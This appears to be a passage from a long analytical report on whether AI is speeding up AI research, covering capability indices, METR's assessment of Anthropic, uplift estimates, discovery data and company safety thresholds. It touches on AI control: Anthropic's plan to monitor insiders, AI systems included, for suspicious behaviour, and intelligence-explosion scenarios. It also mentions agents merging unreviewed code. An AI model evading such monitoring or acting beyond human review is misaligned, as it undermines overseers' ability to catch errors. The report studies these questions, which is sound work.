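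It may also overstate how much the human steps limit the pace, because a company can drop a step without automating it well. For example, a company could remove the review bottleneck at once by letting agents merge code that nobody has read. Its research would look faster, at least until the errors that reviewers used to catch slowed it down.

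## Whether AI capabilities are growing faster

Having AI do more of the research at an AI company speeds up the self-improvement loop only if new models improve faster as a result. Checking this requires a measure of ability that works for models from both 2023 and late 2026, and no single benchmark stays useful that long. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models master a new benchmark almost as soon as it appears. Somebody then writes a harder one, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones.

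### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A capability index gets round this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a formula much like the ones that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams:

$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty (the ability at which a model scores 50%), and $a_b$ is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores.

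Suppose model X took only an old test and scored 73%, and model Z took only a new test and also scored 73%. Model Y took both, scoring 92% on the old test and 38% on the new one. In log odds, Y is about 1.5 ahead of X on the old test and about 1.5 behind Z on the new one. If ten points on the index are worth 1 in log odds on both tests, Y is about 15 points above X, and Z is about 15 points above Y. Z is therefore about 30 points above X, even though each scored 73% on the test it took.

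The comparison depends on models like Y. If Y's developer had trained it specifically for the new test, that test would look easier than it is, and Z's score on the index would be too low. The scale's zero and units are also arbitrary, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the ability of 80. And a ten-point gain may matter more or less in practice at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

Anthropic's version, AECI, covers the company's internal models as well as those it has released.

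### Finding a change of slope

The usual test for acceleration is to fit two straight lines that meet at a date $t_0$:

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t-t_0)$$

The index $y$ rises by $b$ points per year before that date and by $b+c$ points per year after it, so the acceleration is $(b+c)/b$.

Measuring whether capabilities are growing faster takes time. In spring 2026 Anthropic fitted a single line through eight of its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and got a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. If the company then released five models at equal intervals over a year, and each landed about 3 points off the trend by chance, the standard error of the new slope would be about 3.8 points a year. If the new slope were measured at 26, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 34, or 1.4 to 2.5 times the old rate. If the five models came out within three months, the standard error would be about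 15, too large for a useful comparison.

The public record contains one clear acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The rate has been roughly steady since then, and Epoch's later estimate, with data up to 1 September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024.

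Progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI was still of little help to AI researchers. (METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down.) The more likely cause is reasoning models, which arrived at about that time and are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. So a new training method can nearly double the rate of progress without any feedback loop, which is a reason for caution about treating later accelerations as evidence of one.

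### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence for a later acceleration comes mainly from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

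thezvi reproduces a summary of the data METR had access to:

- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- the history of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas, and spending on agents over time
- headcount, and which staff had contributed which advances
- code output, and surveys in which teams estimated their own uplift
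- about 15 interviews with key staff

Anthropic held back a small number of items that it considered too sensitive.

METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* expresses the same result differently, saying that benchmark progress over the past year about equals that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a result that is easy to check. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff did not all agree, but most of those on the project accepted the doubling.

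METR looked for the cause in the inputs to research. It had thought a clear acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to cause one. METR concluded from its data that training compute had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would be adding about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2.

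Ruling out training compute still leaves other explanations. Anthropic could have found an unusually good training method, as the whole industry seems to have done in 2024, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the pace of progress in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI.

METR puts the least trust in the assessment's most dramatic figure, the roughly twelvefold uplift that staff reported in informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Respondents may also have been thinking of their speed rather than the value of their work. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median participant reported working 3 times as fast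 with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might soon slow progress, such as a shortage of data, compute for training or experiments, or better algorithms. It saw no sign of a serious one in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as more details came in.

### What the unreleased models add

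In spring 2026, Anthropic's public models alone left reasonable doubt about whether progress had sped up. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above the old trend line, or about five months ahead of it, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about 1 point above the line. Todd suggested that Mythos might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had caught up after lagging on ECI. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of compute on one model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. That would bring future progress forward without changing the long-run rate.

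The internal models make these explanations less convincing. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding recent unreleased models raised METR's estimate to 1.9. A fluke is less likely when several later models are also above the old trend. METR's compute data, which Todd didn't have, are also evidence against the idea that Anthropic was just spending more on training.

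Anyone who adds internal models has to date them the same way as the others. If older models were dated by their release and newer ones by the end of their training runs, the newer ones would appear months too early and the trend line would look too steep. It also helps to include old unreleased models, and METR had one from 2022.

The gap between public and internal models also helps explain why the public ECI trend has looked steady. That trend follows the best released model from any developer, so it doesn't reflect unreleased models or gains that only bring one company level with its rivals.

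### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they now get about ten times as much done. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report. The estimate takes three steps:

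1. Better software must explain the whole acceleration. A model's ability depends on its training compute and on "compute multipliers", which are changes that get the same result from less compute. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and compute still supplies one, software must now supply three, so it is advancing three times as fast. If software had supplied two-thirds of the progress to start with, it would need to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
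2. Research labour must rise by the square of that. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, that each can partly replace the other, and that AI has sped up only the labour. Research effort is then proportional to the square root of labour, so discovering multipliers 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. The uplift must keep growing. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at much the same rate as before. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift is around 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

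Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp that gives each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring nine more people per researcher would achieve much less, because people on large teams slow each other down.

The third step may be bigger than it looks. Suppose that, at the old pace, research effort had to double every year to keep progress steady. At 2.5 times that pace, ideas get as much harder in one year as they used to in two and a half, so effort has to grow 5.7-fold a year. Hiring and new chips still provide the usual doubling, so AI must supply the remaining factor of 2.8. Under the square rule, that requires AI's uplift to labour to grow 8-fold in a year. An uplift that started at about 6 would have to reach 12 after four months and 50 after a year. An uplift of 50 is hard to believe, which fits METR's view that other causes accounted for much of the initial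 acceleration.

The result of the first two steps is also sensitive to the assumptions. Changing one at a time gives:

| Assumption | Uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|
| AI doubles overall progress, software supplied half of it, and labour has half the weight in research | 9 times |
| Software supplied two-thirds of progress | 6.3 times |
| AI makes overall progress 1.4 times as fast | 3.2 times |
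| AI makes overall progress 3 times as fast | 25 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 4.8 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 39 times |

If compute for experiments is harder to replace with labour than Cotra assumes, even unlimited labour might not explain the speed-up. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour would only double research effort, so it could not triple the rate of discovery. Either experiments limit research less than that, or AI has also made experiments need less compute and yield more information, which Cotra's model leaves out, or AI isn't responsible for the whole doubling in the pace of capability growth.

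Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the staff's own figure of 12, but the match adds little evidence given METR's low opinion of that poll. In a survey, OpenAI's research staff valued their agents at roughly a 1.7-fold gain in labour. If Anthropic's true uplift is anywhere near that, AI can't have doubled progress on Cotra's assumptions. The two companies may differ, and people may undervalue their agents, but a careful measurement of researcher uplift would test METR's conclusion about the cause.

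### Reasons to doubt the doubling

One reason METR gives for why it might be overestimating the acceleration is that Anthropic could have been progressing unusually slowly before October 2025. The acceleration is the new rate divided by the old one, so a low old rate inflates it. If a normal rate for a company in Anthropic's position would have been 17 points a year rather than 13.6, a new rate of 26 would be an acceleration of only 1.5 times.

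Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would make part of the recent rise an illusion. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make comparing them misleading. Using 1.4 instead of 1.9 reduces the uplift in Cotra's second step from 9 to about 3.

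The estimate also depends on how one analyses a small number of models. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable alternative analyses. A result of 1.1 would hardly count as an acceleration, while 2.9 would be a larger acceleration than any Anthropic has claimed.

AECI, like most indexes, consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, which are the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most. METR accepts this and limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, saying it is less sure about broader ones. But it also cites evidence that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. The objection only partly weakens the case for a self-improvement loop, because a lot of AI research is well specified. It would be serious if choosing research directions turned out to be the main constraint.

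The hidden evidence is harder to deal with. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Even the evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the report, said revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. In a 5 November statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

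Anthropic's earlier public statements lean toward understating how much AI speeds up its research, though a company preparing to sell shares to the public might want to look fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

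### A similar bend at OpenAI

Evidence from one company might reflect something peculiar to it, so comparable data from a rival are valuable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) gives figures on how well the company's models predict text after pre-training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and lower values mean better prediction.

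Log-perplexity is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports values on OpenAI's main test set. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, equivalent to a typical probability of 37% for the right token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A recent model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems scored about 0.76, or 47%. This measure doesn't depend on a choice of benchmark questions, and a model can't saturate it in the usual way.

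*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the log-perplexity of 13 models on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. It fits two joined lines to the data, with a change of slope in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

The two ratios concern different quantities, so they don't show that OpenAI has accelerated more than Anthropic. OpenAI's ratio is also large because its old slope is very small. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. At the old slope, that drop would take about three and a half years. Loss seems to have fallen steeply, then hardly at all for almost three years, and now seems to be falling steeply again. During the flat stretch, reasoning training produced large gains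 that this measure doesn't capture. Changes in how models divide text into tokens, or more code in the training data, could also affect the measure.

OpenAI's explanation also differs from the one METR gave for Anthropic. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, though it says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Evidence from two companies now suggests that something sped up between late 2025 and early 2026, but no one has judged AI to be the main cause except in Anthropic's case. The timing could be similar because both companies benefited from better coding agents, or because they adopted similar training methods or got new chips at about the same time.

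In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that log-perplexity is a good candidate for tracking progress. He quotes someone at METR as saying that much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. If so, observers who track only the size of training runs would miss much of the acceleration.

### What forecasters expected

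In 2025 METR ran a small study of what forecasters thought would happen if AI began to speed up AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains why the question was urgent: if recent trends continue, in under a decade AI agents might match human researchers on difficult projects that take months, and in some economic models, automating research would then compress many years of progress into months.

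METR found two years of progress in one at Anthropic, which is far milder than many years in a few months. But the speed-up came sooner than that scenario suggests, since in October 2026 AI was mainly assisting people and agents still couldn't match researchers on long, open-ended projects. In the economic models, rapid acceleration depends on full automation, so they are little help in estimating the speed-up from assistance alone.

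More specific expectations were mostly too low. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year is below METR's confidence interval, and thezvi says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Six weeks before the assessment came out, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its document for Claude Opus 5.5. Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and thinks it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. That conclusion depends on whether the acceleration keeps growing.

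### One jump or a growing speed-up

Because ideas get harder to find, a single improvement in researchers' tools would not keep progress at double speed indefinitely. If AI has kept progress at double speed for months, its contribution has probably been growing, and METR believes it has. But if that contribution grows only enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, the pace stays constant. A runaway process requires it to grow faster.

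The AECI data don't yet show whether the pace of progress has settled at a new constant rate or is still rising. If the old rate was 13.6 points a year and the following year brought a gain of about 26 points, the rate may have jumped to 26 at the start and stayed there, or climbed smoothly from 13.6 to 38. The two curves are never more than about 3 points apart during that year, and a single model can easily be that far off trend.

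The two cases then diverge quickly. Six months later, the total gain is about 39 points at the constant pace and about 48 at the rising one, and this 9-point gap should be visible in the combined results of several models. By spring 2027, someone with access to Anthropic's internal scores should be able to tell the two cases apart, if the tests can still measure the newest models. A more gradual rise in the pace would take longer to detect.

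For now there are only hints. METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. Staff estimates of their own uplift also doubled within a few months, but METR trusts those figures least. The published estimates, which went from 1.5 or more to 1.7 and then 1.9, don't track a changing rate, since the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data.

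## Signs outside the laboratories: discoveries, software and economic growth

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effects should eventually show up outside AI companies, in published discoveries, new software and economic statistics. Anyone can look at these, while few people can check a company's internal benchmark scores.

### Vinge's symptoms

In 1993 Vinge described the signs he expected as the Singularity approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, and technological unemployment would finally arrive. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon seem commonplace.

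He also wrote that failure would look like hardware leveling off in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the design work needed to improve it further. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) added an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which ambitious software projects collapse, nobody can make use of faster chips, and manufacturers stop improving them for lack of demand.

A 2013 essay on Edge checked Vinge's forecast after twenty years and concluded that "All the symptoms are absent". That is no longer true. Writing code is a fairly high-level job, and AI does most of it at Anthropic, though mass unemployment hasn't followed. Radical ideas also become commonplace quickly. In April 2025 Dwarkesh Patel remarked that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single discovery. Sixteen months later researchers were trying to work out how much the models had sped up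 discovery.

Hardware also kept improving. Vinge (2010) judged that it was on track and kept his original dates for the Singularity. The speed of the fastest supercomputers grew by 82% a year from 2007 to 2016, and the supply of AI chips has grown even faster in recent years.

The evidence from software is harder to interpret. In a 2005 talk, Vinge suggested that the Singularity might not happen because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar pattern, with each doubling of compute adding roughly the same number of points. But its units are arbitrary, and time horizons have grown exponentially over the same period.

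Most of Vinge's positive symptoms would also appear under ordinary progress, because machines have been taking over more skilled work for two centuries. Stalled hardware would have been strong evidence against a Singularity, but the fact that hardware hasn't stalled is only weak evidence for one. A Singularity may also arrive without any symptoms. In his 2008 essay "Signs of the Singularity", quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge imagines a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours.

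### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in national statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017, final version 2021) models an economy that uses labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software. Information capital improves rapidly while labour hardly grows. How the economy then grows depends on how easily one can replace the other.

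If computers and labour are good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ above 1), businesses shift towards computers as they improve. Computers then earn a growing share of income, so further improvements have a larger effect on the whole economy, and growth accelerates. If $\sigma$ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually make almost no difference.

In the standard version of this model, when effective capital per worker grows by a factor $x$, the ratio of capital's income to labour's changes by a factor of

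$$x^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Nordhaus ran a simulation with $\sigma$ at 1.25, which makes the exponent 0.2. For capital's share of income to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's share to labor's must rise sixfold, from 2/3 to 4. Effective capital per worker must therefore grow by a factor of 6<sup>5</sup>, or nearly 7,800. With capital improving by 10% a year, growth in the simulation exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. If $\sigma$ were 0.8, the same 7,800-fold growth would cut capital's share from 40% to about 7%.

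Nordhaus put the Singularity at the point where the economy grows by 20% a year, which happens in the simulation when capital's share passes about 80%. He then applied six tests to the United States:

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | US record to 2014 or 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily ($\sigma$ above 1) | About 1 for the whole economy | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
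| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% is due only around 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Fell slowly relative to output, then levelled off | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising slowly | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity accelerates outside information technology, which would reveal gains that the statistics miss | No broad acceleration | Negative |

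He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would raise overall growth, and found that they were shifting slightly away from those goods. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

Nordhaus's data end years before the current AI systems, so his negative results aren't evidence against them. Newer figures would have to differ greatly from the old trends to change his conclusion. At the pace he measured, capital's share would have risen about five points between 2015 and 2026 even without recent AI, so a rise of that size would only continue the old trend. A few years of faster productivity growth would also be weak evidence because, as Nordhaus notes, productivity can rise for other reasons.

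The model also has little to do with self-improvement. *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus's tests would detect machines replacing labour across the economy, but AI research could speed up a great deal before that happened.

### Vulnerabilities, theorems and algorithms

Discoveries reflect research more directly than national income does. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected every public data series on discoveries they could find for METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). They looked for a change of slope around January 2026, whether or not anyone had credited AI with the discoveries. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and the researchers warn that errors probably remain.

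The clearest acceleration is in security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The fourth column below scales the 2026 counts to a full year:

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Annual pace relative to 2025 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
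| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Only 1.3% of the Microsoft reports mention AI. Either most finders don't say they used it, or companies are also spending more on conventional searches because they fear AI attackers. Serious flaws have increased less than minor ones. The security company Vulncheck counted 45% more reported vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that were known to have been exploited. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is reported, so the gap may close. Discovery may also slow again once AI has worked through the flaws in old code.

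METR considers an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that papers on the same server don't seem to contain more results than before, and that theorems haven't become less error-prone since 2022.

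Lists of famous open problems are a better guide, though they provide few data points. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100, of which people solved 13 between 2019 and 2025. In roughly the first eight months after his December 2025 revision, three more were at least partly solved, two of them by AI. At the earlier rate, the chance of three or more solutions in that time would be about one in eight. AI also helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list. Solutions to Erdős's problems have increased too, but they had already increased in 2024, and METR can't explain why.

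Algorithms matter most for an intelligence explosion, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven series on algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and that rate didn't change in 2026. The record for compressing a fixed copy of Wikipedia hasn't improved since October 2023. AI has set records in two contests to train small neural networks quickly, cutting the record time in one by about 23%, but these gains aren't large by the contests' historical standards.

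METR finds this puzzling, because in January 2026 a simple system improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. One possible reason is a difference in spending. Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and nobody has spent a comparable amount on chess programs. Another is that some problems may suit language models better than others.

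Secrecy is the most important explanation here. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has a strong reason to keep it private, whereas a vulnerability usually has to become public once somebody fixes it. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier models, which may hold back results in the public contests. So the public record is least complete for the discoveries that would drive a self-improvement loop. The flat series are some evidence that AI hasn't sped up algorithm design in general, but they hardly conflict with an acceleration inside a few companies.

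### More code, slightly more software

AI should affect ordinary output first in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using the tools privately.

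Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). The effect on finished products was much smaller. These developers worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

Even the new releases don't seem to have attracted many users. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

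Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the remaining human steps, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is only 0.25. This estimate is more directly relevant to an intelligence explosion than anything in the national accounts. With that elasticity and equal weights on the two inputs in the earlier formula for research effort, even unlimited AI labour would raise total effort by only 26%.

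If AI research worked like this, AI couldn't have caused most of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. But an app developer has to attract customers, while a researcher who makes training cheaper can use the result at once. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, including the code AI companies use to build models. And the estimate applies only while people do the later steps. An agent that could review code reliably would remove a bottleneck instead of adding work to it.

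### Participants and observers

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He distinguishes "insiders", software intelligences taking part in the explosion, from "outsiders", people whose thinking stays at its normal speed. In an example he borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months, so outsiders would see infinitely many doublings in four years. Insiders running on those computers would still experience two years of work per doubling, so they might notice no acceleration.

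Hutter thinks outsiders would see things speed up, but only up to a point. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind as they did so. Inspectors could fall behind too. If Anthropic's models had been doubling in efficiency every eleven weeks, METR's first measurements there would have been one doubling out of date by the end of its visit.

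How much outsiders see also depends on where the growth comes from. Hutter calls an explosion "inward" if a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, and "outward" if more matter becomes computers. Better software on existing chips resembles the inward kind and needs no new factories or power stations that outsiders could observe. An outward explosion would be visible in construction, electricity use and chip sales long before it showed in general prosperity. Hutter thought computing was growing in both ways.

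### Whether a quiet economy is reassuring

IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) says that the Singularity would "spark explosive economic growth". Ordinary growth does not necessarily mean that no Singularity is coming.

An ordinary-looking economy is strong evidence against an explosion that has been transforming the economy for years, but almost no evidence against one that is still a few years away. Suppose the economy would look ordinary today in 90% of cases where an explosion is a few years away, and in 97% of cases where none is coming. Seeing an ordinary economy then lowers the probability of an approaching explosion from 10% to 9.3%. Now suppose the claim is that an explosion has been transforming the economy for five years, and that economic statistics would still look ordinary in only 5% of such cases. The same observation lowers the probability of that claim from 10% to about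 0.6%.

The early stages are hard to see in economic output. If AI companies produced 0.3% of a country's output and tripled it in a year, total output would be only 0.6% higher, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. A company can also move chips from serving customers to research, which would speed up self-improvement while leaving the rest of the economy with less AI to use.

The argument is stronger against a slow explosion that has to be funded by its own revenue. If sales of better models must pay for the next generation's chips, customers have to find the models useful, and this should eventually raise output somewhere. So far customers are paying, as the AI companies' fast-growing revenue shows. Investors and customers can be wrong for a while, but if use of the resulting software stays flat for several more years, that revenue will be hard to sustain. A fall in revenue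 would slow chip purchases, though a company could still improve its software on the chips it already had.

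## Tracking the signs: thresholds, disclosure and outside inspection

The most direct signs of an intelligence explosion appear inside AI companies, which largely decide how much of this evidence outsiders see. Three leading companies have published thresholds, meaning levels of AI ability or speeds of progress at which they plan to take extra precautions. A threshold gives useful warning only if the company can tell when it has reached that level or speed and then acts differently.

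### What the thresholds demand

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings the progress that would take two years at a baseline rate. For a doubling to count:

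- The pace has to be measured against two baselines: the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Whether progress counts as having doubled can depend on the baseline. Suppose a company's models now gain 26 points a year on a capability index. Without AI's help they would have gained 12, because ideas are getting harder to find, but in the company's best earlier stretch they gained 15 a year. The current pace is more than double the first baseline but less than double the second. METR's 1.9-fold estimate compares Anthropic's pace with the company's trend before October 2025, which may not match either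 kind of baseline.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have comparable thresholds. The table summarizes their 2025 wording. Both companies revise these documents, so the current wording may differ.

| Company | Threshold for acceleration | Threshold for full automation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one, plausibly due in large part to AI | A model that could replace all research staff at competitive cost | Closer monitoring, stronger security, alignment tests and reports open to outside review |
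| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": as useful to every researcher as a very good mid-career engineer would have been in 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Stronger security at High; at Critical, a halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use |

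A company whose progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold and arguably Google DeepMind's, but would be well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. That pace also has to last, so after three months OpenAI would have made fifteen months of progress at the old rate before it could confirm that it had reached the level. A superhuman research agent would be an earlier sign, if people could agree on what counts as superhuman.

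OpenAI's High level is much closer. In July the company placed all its GPT-5.6 models below it. Later, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, which is almost the same comparison that defines High. This suggests that the company is at or near that level, though a stated preference isn't a measurement.

Anthropic's threshold triggers no pause. The company's main plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to record critical AI-development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. It also wants its own testers to find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic lists stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible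 Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time.

### Anthropic's threshold from May to November

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's models had already mastered most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's May *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey in detail.

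The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to rule the threshold in or out, which METR thought might nudge them towards ruling it out.

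Anthropic wrote to the five people who at first gave a more worrying answer to clarify what they meant, but not to the people whose answers were reassuring. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this only because Anthropic gave it more detail than it gave the public.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. It recommended a larger survey with an option such as "below 1%", and asked Anthropic to also report earlier signs, such as how fast its algorithms were becoming more efficient and how much it was spending on research.

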